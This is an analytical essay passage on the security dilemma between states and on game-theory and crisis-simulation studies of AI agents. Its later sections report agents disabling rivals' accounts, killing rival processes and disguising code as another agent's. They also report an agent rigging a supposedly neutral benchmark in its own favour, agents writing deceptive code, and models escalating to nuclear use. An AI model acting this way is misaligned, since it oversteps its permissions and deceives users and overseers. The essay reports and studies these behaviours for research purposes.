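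Kydd's thesis also concerns states that reason well, and Lindley and Schildkraut try to measure how often states that start wars reason badly. They assume that these states intend to win, so a loss tends to indicate miscalculation. In the 79 wars they studied, the states that attacked first won 55 per cent of the time, and only 33 per cent of the time since 1945. But losing is a poor test of miscalculation for frightened states. If a state is sure that war is coming, and its chance of winning is 40 per cent now but will be only 10 per cent in five years, it may be right to attack even though it will probably lose.

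### Was 1914 a war between frightened defenders?

The First World War is the best-known candidate for a war between security seekers. Germany planned to defeat France quickly, before Russia could mobilise its full army. Russian mobilisation therefore threatened Germany even if Tsar Nicholas II meant it only as a precaution. Both he and Kaiser Wilhelm hesitated in ways that rulers bent on conquest probably wouldn't have. On 28 July, after reading Serbia's reply to Austria's ultimatum, Wilhelm decided that there was no longer any reason for war. Nicholas approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again the next day under pressure from his advisers.

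But Germany had promised early in July to support Austria against Serbia, knowing this might mean war with Russia. It rejected a British proposal for a conference. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, passed Wilhelm's second thoughts on to Vienna late and in a weakened form. By September his office had a list of war aims that included controlling Belgium and annexing French ore fields.

The historian Fritz Fischer used such documents to argue that Germany had sought the war to become a world power. The September list is weak evidence of what German leaders wanted in July, because their ambitions may have grown once the war began and victory seemed near. Fear and ambition were also hard to separate for the many Germans who, as Jervis notes, saw the choice before the war as "world power or decline".

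Germany is also hard to treat as a single actor in this case. The Kaiser had second thoughts, while Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had argued since 1912 that war should come sooner rather than later because Russia was growing stronger. Moltke was afraid, but he could hold that view without doubting Russia's present motives. Germany and Austria also had an open dispute with Russia over the Balkans. Even if both sides were acting defensively out of fear, the war looks more like Fearon's commitment problem than a case of two contented states failing to see that the other was contented too.

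Some scholars put more weight on European generals' belief in 1914 that attacking was much easier than defending. If such beliefs, or the conditions behind them, make war likely, we should see more wars in other periods that favoured the attacker. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) looked for that pattern and found "decidedly mixed" support, although Van Evera takes the opposite view of the record. So 1914 may be a case of two security seekers fighting out of fear, but it doesn't show that offensive advantages regularly make such states fight.

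### Was the Cold War a misunderstanding?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argues that most of the mistrust between the superpowers after 1945 was justified, because the Soviet Union was not a security seeker. Many people have thought instead that both sides were willing to compromise but were too mistrustful to do so. Jervis starts from the security dilemma but ends up fairly close to Kydd's view.

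Jervis points out that Stalin tried to expand in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea, and held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, privately told an American correspondent that the Soviet Union would answer Western concessions with further demands. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so Western reassurance would not have suited him.

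His successors saw better prospects for peace, but they still expected and wanted communism to spread. Soviet leaders were therefore greedy in the sense used here, but they were much more cautious than Hitler. They were unwilling to risk what they already had, and the archives have not revealed any serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

According to Jervis, the United States would gladly have frozen the status quo, but its leaders did not think this was possible. They tried instead to reduce Soviet influence through means such as covert action and psychological warfare. Their motives were mainly defensive, but the policy's effects looked much like expansion.

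On this evidence, the Cold War was mostly a conflict between a security seeker and a mildly greedy state, so it can't show whether two security seekers would have fought. It fits Kydd's advice to suspect greed when a rivalry lasts, although Jervis doubts that diplomacy could have ended the Cold War even if American leaders had been more conciliatory.

Parts of the rivalry still resembled a spiral. The Soviet army in Europe was larger than it needed to be and organised for attack, even though Soviet leaders after 1950 apparently never seriously considered an all-out, unprovoked attack. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States developed more nuclear forces in response. Jervis blames the Soviet posture on weak civilian control, because few political leaders were well informed about it and neither Brezhnev nor his successors wanted to confront the generals. This was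 a failure of decision-making, so it does not show that fully rational governments would have done the same.

Fear also made the superpowers more careful. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, though in retrospect he probably did not have to. Khrushchev could probably have obtained more for his own concessions. Each settled for less than he might have won because failing to agree was so dangerous.

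In his 2005 book, Kydd treats Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s as costly signals that persuaded the West to trust him. But Jervis notes that the Cold War ended only after the Soviet Union had changed fundamentally and given up its view of international politics as a class struggle. If so, Gorbachev's signals revealed a new motive rather than one the West had overlooked for forty years.

### What happens when experimenters assign the motives?

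In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes tested Kydd's two-round model. Their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, played repeatedly in 18 laboratory sessions at Purdue University and produced 8,046 observations. In each game, the experimenters paired players at random and assigned each one a type, either security seeker or greedy. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

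In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents if it defected while its partner cooperated, 33 cents if both defected, and nothing if it cooperated while its partner defected. For greedy players, the first two amounts were swapped. The first round used the same payments multiplied by a weight between 0.2 and 2. After seeing their partner's first move, players guessed the partner's type, stated how confident they were, and earned 50 cents if the guess was right.

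Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. At the lowest stakes, security seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperation revealed little. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85 per cent of them, but many security seekers were afraid to cooperate. Two security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between. Players' trust also rose more after a riskier gesture, as it should by Bayes' rule.

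However, the effects were much smaller than the model predicts. According to the model, pairs of security seekers should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent. Even when players began with two-thirds trust, it peaked at 54 per cent. At one-third trust, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes. Any weight from 0.67 to 2 would work at this level of trust, according to the earlier calculation with equivalent payoffs, so the failures were not caused by too narrow a range of workable weights.

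A pair succeeds only if both players cooperate, so pairs succeed less often than individuals cooperate. If partners chose independently, a 54 per cent success rate would mean that each security seeker cooperated about 73 per cent of the time. But one player's pessimism also gives others a reason to defect. With these payoffs, a security seeker should cooperate if their partner is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If two thirds of partners are security seekers, 73 per cent of those cooperate, and greedy players never do, the chance that a partner cooperates is only 49 per cent. A fully rational security seeker who had learned nothing from the first round would then defect.

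Many players were more pessimistic than the other participants' behaviour justified. Yoder and Haynes worked out when a security seeker should have cooperated in the first round, given how the others actually played. In those conditions, security seekers still defected 43.4 per cent of the time. With two-thirds trust and a weight of 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, while defecting earned 65.

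The defectors also learned less from their partners. When a partner cooperated, the defectors' trust rose by an average of about 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, while the cooperators did so 79 per cent of the time. Dislike of risk might explain some of the defections, but it does not explain the worse guesses. Players did not improve with practice.

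These results suggest that real people do not reassure each other easily, but they do not contradict Kydd's claim about fully rational actors, because much of the failure came from players who misread good evidence. We also cannot use the percentages to estimate how often governments would succeed. Policymakers may reason better than students, can watch a rival for years, and have much more to lose than a dollar.

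### Would people attack when there is nothing to gain?

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for a game in which each player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 a round from lotteries. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. Players could also pay AU$1.50 to strike, with a last chance in a thirteenth round.

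A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the victim's past lottery earnings and 90 per cent of its future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered this loss. (The instructions used neutral words such as "token" and "deactivate".)

Many of the students behaved very differently from how players should behave if they care only about money and know this about each other. Such players should neither buy rockets nor strike. A strike in the last round costs money and gains nothing, so nobody should fear one. Players therefore have no reason in the round before to buy rockets, or to strike to prevent an arms race, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

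| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 | AU$7.22 |
| Players cannot see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | AU$2.43 |
| The same, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 | AU$3.27 |

When rockets were visible, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the strikes came as soon as the lead appeared. When rockets were hidden, one player gained a lead in 16 pairs without knowing it, and none of these players struck. Secrecy reduced attacks but not spending on arms. Trade also reduced attacks, since a player who struck gave up their share of a further AU$7 in every later round.

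Striking could save money once an arms race seemed likely. A player with a one-rocket lead after the first round might have to spend AU$11 to keep up with a determined rival, while a strike cost only AU$1.50. A selfish player who expected the race to continue could therefore rationally attack, despite gaining nothing from the victim's loss. The expense of an arms race can also make peace less attractive in real life, as in Fearon's model.

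Abbink and colleagues controlled the payments but not the students' private feelings. In the version with visible rockets, three players attacked in the final round, when this could only cost them money. They may have been spiteful, so other players had some reason to be afraid. The experiment shows that people often arm and sometimes attack without any material prize. It does not show that fully rational players who knew each other's motives would do so.

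### Do people read a rival's moves fairly?

Experiments with a named rival can capture beliefs that an abstract game leaves out. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), they report that the people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals drove Americans' opinions further apart.

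Bayes' rule would normally produce a different pattern. Suppose a gesture is twice as likely to come from a security seeker as from a greedy state. Someone who was 80 per cent sure that the state was a security seeker should become about 89 per cent sure, and someone who was 20 per cent sure should become about 33 per cent sure, so the sceptic's trust should rise by more percentage points. A sceptic could rationally keep the same level of trust only by thinking that a greedy Iran would have been just as willing to make the same concessions. That belief might be a considered judgement about the agreement or an excuse for ignoring it, and we cannot tell which from a change in stated trust alone.

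Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published as *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They found evidence in both countries that people fail to appreciate how their own side's defensive actions look to the other side. In the earlier example, a similar error reduced a government's trust in a peaceful neighbour to 8 per cent.

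Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that scholars had overstated the benefits of asking people to imagine the other side's point of view, and that doing so could backfire when people felt that the other side threatened their identity or goals. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study of how Americans and Chinese see each other, is also wary of using this method to correct misperception. What people imagine depends on what they already believe about the rival. An American who thinks China wants to dominate Asia may become more alarmed after imagining Beijing's point of view, and this alarm is not a mistake if the belief is correct.

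## Do AI agents behave like rational security seekers towards one another?

Experimenters can give an AI agent a motive as they did with students, by telling it what each outcome is worth. They can also run thousands of games cheaply and read the reasoning an agent writes before it moves. Most agents in these studies are language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from huge amounts of human text. Each agent gets a written prompt with the rules, its role and what has happened so far.

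### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether Kydd or the critics are right, a study would need some agents that have only security goals and therefore rank mutual peace above a successful attack. No agent could know whether its partner was greedy, and agents would need a way to make gestures that harm a greedy agent more than a security seeker. No published study seems to have combined all three conditions.

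Yoder and Haynes's experiment with students would be easy to adapt for AI agents. Experimenters could ask each agent after every move how far it trusted its partner, then compare the answers with Bayes' rule. If pairs of security seekers usually ended up cooperating, that would support Kydd. If they attacked each other even though their stated trust followed Bayes' rule, the critics would have a much stronger case. If they failed to cooperate because they misread clear gestures, as many students did, we would learn little about fully rational actors.

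Testing this is difficult partly because a prompt may not fully determine what an agent tries to achieve. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), experimenters assigned models selfish or cooperative personalities. Pairs of GPT-4o agents with cooperative personalities still cooperated fully at the end of repeated games, but such pairs of Mistral Large agents did not always. A good test would therefore first check what an agent does when it knows that its partner will cooperate. A security seeker should cooperate too, while a greedy agent should exploit the partner.

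Two recent papers supply parts of the design. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses a repeated stag hunt in which agents rely on possibly corrupted reports of each other's moves. It compares the agents' choices with a belief-based reference, but warns that a match would not prove the agents hold such beliefs. Every player has stag hunt payoffs, so none is greedy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes a hidden type. In its formal model, a state that may gain a decisive advantage from AI tries to show that it would not abuse that advantage, for example by tying its hands or sinking costs. The other state's motives are not in doubt, so an experiment based on this model would test reassurance in only one direction.

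### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

Two security seekers who know each other's payoffs face a stag hunt, so AI agents that behave like rational security seekers should at least be able to play one. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games with four small models, and a quarter of the games were stag hunts. In these, cooperating earned an agent 5 if its partner cooperated and 0 if not, while defecting earned it 3 if its partner cooperated and 1 if not. Cooperating therefore had the higher expected payoff whenever the partner was more than one-third likely to cooperate.

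Many of the agents played erratically. Across all four types of game, they changed their action between rounds 64 per cent of the time, and two of the models switched almost every round. They switched even in a game where cooperating was best whatever the partner did, so fear of the partner cannot explain the switching. When agents could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, switching fell to 19 per cent and mutual cooperation became much more common, even though the messages were free and non-binding. These models are far weaker than those in the other studies, though, so their play is a poor guide to how stronger agents would behave.

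*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mostly newer models in a prisoner's dilemma played once. All except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The experimenters then told each agent how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent but always cooperated by somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. Three of the six switched abruptly, as a rational actor with a trust threshold would.

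Other responses were harder to defend. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80, but went back to never cooperating at higher scores. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, which is the standard advice for a single prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, the score affected choices mainly when it was low. Each rate comes from only ten samples, so small differences mean little.

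*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, over 51,906 trials. The models did about equally well in coordination games, which include the stag hunt, but they differed much more in whether they would exploit a partner, with cooperation rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

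Nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, yet Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, the last. It behaved like a greedy actor that waits until exploitation is safe. Opus often passed up the same gain, as a security seeker would, although Affonso cannot rule out that Opus simply failed to reason backwards from the end.

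Their opening moves were much more alike. Opus cooperated in about 99 per cent of first rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 87 per cent. If a partner initially thought it was equally likely to be facing either one, a cooperative first move should make it only about 53 per cent confident that it was facing Opus. Early cooperation by Yoder's rising states is similarly weak evidence of their type.

A model's record may also stop being useful after an upgrade. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent over several generations, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 per cent to 57 per cent. In an earlier tournament that Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran in 2025, Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's was very cooperative. Kydd assumes that a player's type stays fixed, but a developer could change it by replacing the model between the gesture and the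 main choice.

### Attack, or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four models in what it calls a repeated security dilemma. In each period, each agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked attacking a passive partner as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while passive. By this report's definitions, every agent was greedy, and none had reason to think its partner wasn't.

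The table shows the share of games that ended in war, with 20 games behind each figure.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |

In these games the agents did not know how long the game would last. When Chupilkin told pairs of agents that there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. The agents often reasoned that attacking would be best in the last period, and therefore in every earlier one. Two security seekers who recognised each other could not reason this way, because attacking a peaceful partner in the last period would leave the attacker worse off than peace.

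Some agents also gave caution as a reason for attacking. GPT-5 wrote in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This is the worst-case rule that Glaser and Kydd reject. An agent that followed it would attack even with a security seeker's payoffs, because the worst result of attacking is mutual war, which is better than being attacked while waiting. Chupilkin could test how much of the violence came from greed by swapping the top two outcomes and rerunning the games.

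The games provide little evidence about how agents learn from each other's restraint, because nearly all the wars started before agents could observe any. In the version without messages, 51 of the 52 wars between two agents began in the first period. Of the 29 games that got past it, 28 stayed peaceful to the end. But 20 of those 28 were between Claude Sonnet agents, which never attacked in this version, so the lasting peace is only weak evidence that agents came to trust a partner that had held back.

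Allowing messages cut the number of first-period wars from 51 to 33, even though agents could not read each other's messages until the second period. Of the games without a first-period war, 46 of 47 stayed peaceful with messages, hardly different from 28 of 29 without them. This timing suggests a different explanation from Chupilkin's, which is that messages reduced war by letting agents signal and return cooperation. Either the prospect of talking later made it worth waiting, or the prompt's mention of messages made the game seem friendlier.

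The agents did offer reassurance once they could talk. GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, and GPT-5 Mini repeatedly promised to do nothing and asked its partner to promise the same. Making these offers required no sacrifice, so a greedy agent could have made them too.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations put agents in richer situations but make it harder to tell their motives apart. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, eight agents ran rival nations for 14 simulated days. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models tested showed some escalation, and a 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results. Developers have since replaced those models.

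In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each game, two agents led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, declared an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

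At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No agent chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing, although agents sometimes returned their forces to the starting line.

Payne made one side the aggressor in every game, and one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so the games don't show two frightened defenders destroying each other. In one game, Claude cited its assigned role: "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." The scenarios also included warnings that losing, hesitating or backing down would have bad consequences, which may help explain why no model made concessions.

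In one scenario, the agents were told that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. A fully rational security seeker that believed this would have had a strong reason to attack. In one game, Gemini launched a full nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude doubted the intelligence report and began by pulling its forces back, and Gemini, its opponent, became less aggressive in response. Claude then gradually built up an advantage and won, so Gemini would have done better to stay suspicious.

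Deadlines had a large effect on one model. The table gives each model's wins against the others and the average level of its actions. On Payne's scale, a full conventional assault is 80, announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, and a limited nuclear strike is 450.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
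| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced defeat by a deadline. Payne suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

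The agents often drew sensible conclusions from each other's conduct. Claude based many of its forecasts on its opponents' habits, and its forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the thousand-point scale. But GPT-5.2 repeatedly expected more restraint than its opponents showed, and other agents made a similar mistake about GPT-5.2. In one game, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of making threats and then holding back, and predicted a conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one. That record came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover, so it was weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 would do with almost no time left.

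Restraint also failed to reassure. Although GPT-5.2 lost ground by holding back, its opponents took its restraint as a sign that they could safely push further. This was a reasonable conclusion. They wanted its territory, so learning that it was peaceful made attacking it more attractive. The situation fits Jervis's deterrence model, so it tells us little about how two security seekers would respond to the same gesture.

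Payne also built in accidents that sometimes made an agent's action more violent than it had chosen, and only that agent knew it was an accident. Some agents hoped the accident would make their opponent think them reckless. Two security seekers would usually want to explain the accident instead. They may also lose less if they misread an accident. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), failing to separate random errors from doubt about the partner did more harm in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt, where a partner has no incentive to exploit cooperation.

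The models again behaved very differently under similar conditions, so the situation alone did not produce a spiral. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

### Are the agents only playing a part?

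A language model trained on many books about the Cold War may imitate how a leader in a crisis is supposed to sound. Payne's prompts encouraged this by basing the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They described one leader as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable. When Gemini played that leader and wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was useful, it was partly repeating its instructions.

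Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its distinctive style, so the historical roles cannot have determined what it did. That is a good answer to the claim that the prompts dictated everything, but it doesn't show that the models would behave the same way without the roles. Each model could still have been playing a role in its own style, as different actors do with the same part.

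The written reasoning cannot settle this either. Chupilkin warns that it is text produced under instructions, not a direct view of a stable state of mind. An agent that writes about fear may be giving the explanation that usually accompanies an attack in human writing. Researchers could get better evidence of why it attacked by changing the payoffs but not the story. They could also change only the story, to see how much of the agent's behaviour came from the wording. Lorè and colleagues did this with six settings, including business, teamwork and international relations, and found that the effect of messages varied considerably between them.

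A simulated defeat also has no consequences for the agent outside the game. The agent may have been trained to finish tasks or follow instructions, but nobody has shown that it values the survival of an invented country. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often real agents would fight. Comparisons within a study are more useful. For example, adding a third agent in Chupilkin's games increased war for all four models.

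Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that was not framed in the language of war. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model, in a set-up inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. In fact, someone had given the others conflicting instructions, but the agents blamed the others' character, as people often do. An agent reasoning well would have considered the possibility of conflicting instructions early, especially since its own work must have looked like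 obstruction to the others.

The agents were not prompted to be hostile, so role-play in a military crisis cannot explain their suspicion. But their tasks were incompatible and at most one could fully succeed, so the agents were not security seekers who could all have kept what they had.

The outcomes depended heavily on the model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In successful episodes, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions. Many apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. In a separate test of whom to believe, where one of four sources often lied, Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the Sonnet models.

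More capable agents were not simply more peaceful. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before looking for a settlement. In some episodes the winner then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, giving up a position in which the others could no longer interfere with its work. This is the closest example in these studies to the reassurance Kydd describes, but the experiment had no greedy agents trying to imitate it.

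In a few episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program ran fastest and let the winner keep the project. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The others accepted the result and gave up their own tasks. This settled the dispute without force, but the users who had asked for the losing versions did not get what they wanted.

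A truce between such agents lasts only if each can tell that the others have removed their scripts. An agent that has recently hidden its own script under a harmless name has good reason to wonder whether the others have done the same.

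## Can AI agents prove their motives to one another better than states can?

An AI agent that suspects another of hiding its motives could, in principle, check by reading the other's code. Governments have to infer each other's motives from gestures, spies and the foreign press. Kydd's conclusion that security seekers do not fight each other depends on their motives being visible, so if AI agents can show each other how they make decisions, they might avoid conflicts that states cannot.

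### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), each program can read the other's code before the game. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by replacing only their own.

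Suppose two greedy actors have the payoffs from the first table. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each actor submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

1. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 4.
2. One player, hoping for 5, submits a different program instead.
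3. The texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects.
4. The player who switched gets 2 at best, so switching does not pay.

The two greedy actors therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, where they would both defect if they chose their moves directly. (The idea is older than its name: *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the exact-copy program to a paper from 1984.)

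Each of these players could cooperate safely even if it were certain that the other was greedy, because it can read the other's program and see what that program will do. Kydd's security seekers can't do this, so they have to work out what a neighbour wants in order to predict what it will do.

The exact-copy program is fragile, however. If one player adds a comment to the code, the program works as before, but the texts differ and both players defect. The same would happen if two developers had the same idea but named a variable differently. If there were ten equally natural ways to write the program and each developer picked one at random, their programs would match only one time in ten.

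The players also have to expect each other to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other. The best reply to a program that always defects is to defect. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in Kydd's two-round game.

### Cooperation without identical code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate even if their code differs. The simplest kind searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. This seems circular when two such programs meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

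A result in logic called Löb's theorem avoids the circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Here X is the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The programs can prove this conditional by reading each other's code. By Löb's theorem, a proof of X therefore exists, so both programs cooperate. Such a program never cooperates with one that defects.

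Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses one that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally, which takes an average of 20 steps. Each earlier simulation then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defected would exploit this one 5 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 2.15, less than the 4 it could get by cooperating.

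Three players are harder to handle because each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing. A shared random signal can solve this by making all the programs stop at the same level.

### Revealing a secret safely

Montgomery argued, against Kydd, that a peaceful state may endanger itself by proving that it is peaceful. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show how computer agents might avoid a similar danger.

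In their example, two countries are close to war over territory. The first offers to divide it but does not know how strong the second country's army is. If the first thinks that army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, which the second will reject if its army is strong. A strong second country could prevent the war by admitting inspectors, but they would see which of two places is its weak point.

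Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sneak attack gains the first country 1 if it hits the weak point and loses it 2 if it hits the wrong place. If the country had to guess, with even odds of being right, it would lose 0.5 on average, so it would not attack. After an inspection, it could be sure of gaining 1. The strong country may therefore prefer to keep the inspectors out and fight.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side has a device that commits it in advance to what it will do and reveal, depending on the other side's device. The strong country's device could admit inspectors only if the other country's device was committed to dividing the land fairly and leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the other did its worst. These outcomes include peaceful ones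 that neither side could otherwise reach.

These countries both want the same land, so they are not pure security seekers, but two security seekers could use the same devices. Yoder noted that arms control inspectors may learn where a state is vulnerable. Governments can't guarantee that inspectors will forget what they saw, but DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

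However, the proof assumes that an agent can hide its private information but cannot falsify it. States need Kydd's costly signals because they can lie about their motives, so the theorem assumes an ability that states lack, which is to prove that what they disclose is true. DiGiovanni and Clifton also say that when they wrote, no human institution or AI system had both the transparency and the ability to commit that their devices need.

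### Language models that exchange programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read and write such programs. They asked each model whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88 per cent of the time after they removed the comments and replaced the class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code.

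If an observer were right 88 per cent of the time about both types of agent, one reading would raise its trust from 50 to 88 per cent. That would still be too little for a state as exposed as Metternich's Austria. Newer models should do better, but the people who wrote these strategies had no reason to disguise them.

Agents could disguise their motives in the main experiment. Each agent, based on the model Kimi K2, wrote a program to play for it and rewrote that program nine times. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program but not its opponent's instructions, and each program could read the other's code as it ran.

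Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant mainly to mislead a reader, and they gained little from it. All three kinds of agent scored best against the cooperative agents, who lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. This mildly supports Kydd's argument, though the cooperative agents had the same payoffs as everyone else, so they were not security seekers in the sense used here.

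Reading code also mattered less than one might expect. The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first round of submissions, while the agents adapted to what they had already seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, which states can also do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. Visible code allowed cooperation in these games but did not guarantee it.

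### What the code leaves out

In those experiments, the neural network wrote a short program, and the program made the moves. The network itself has no line of code that specifies when it will cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that its commitments may be hidden in a huge set of learned numbers, so agents from different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing a model's source code may be impractical.

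An agent can avoid some of this difficulty by handing a decision to a short program that others can read. This would work well for releasing a payment once goods arrive, but badly for deciding whether a rival's troop movement is hostile, because nobody can write a short program for that.

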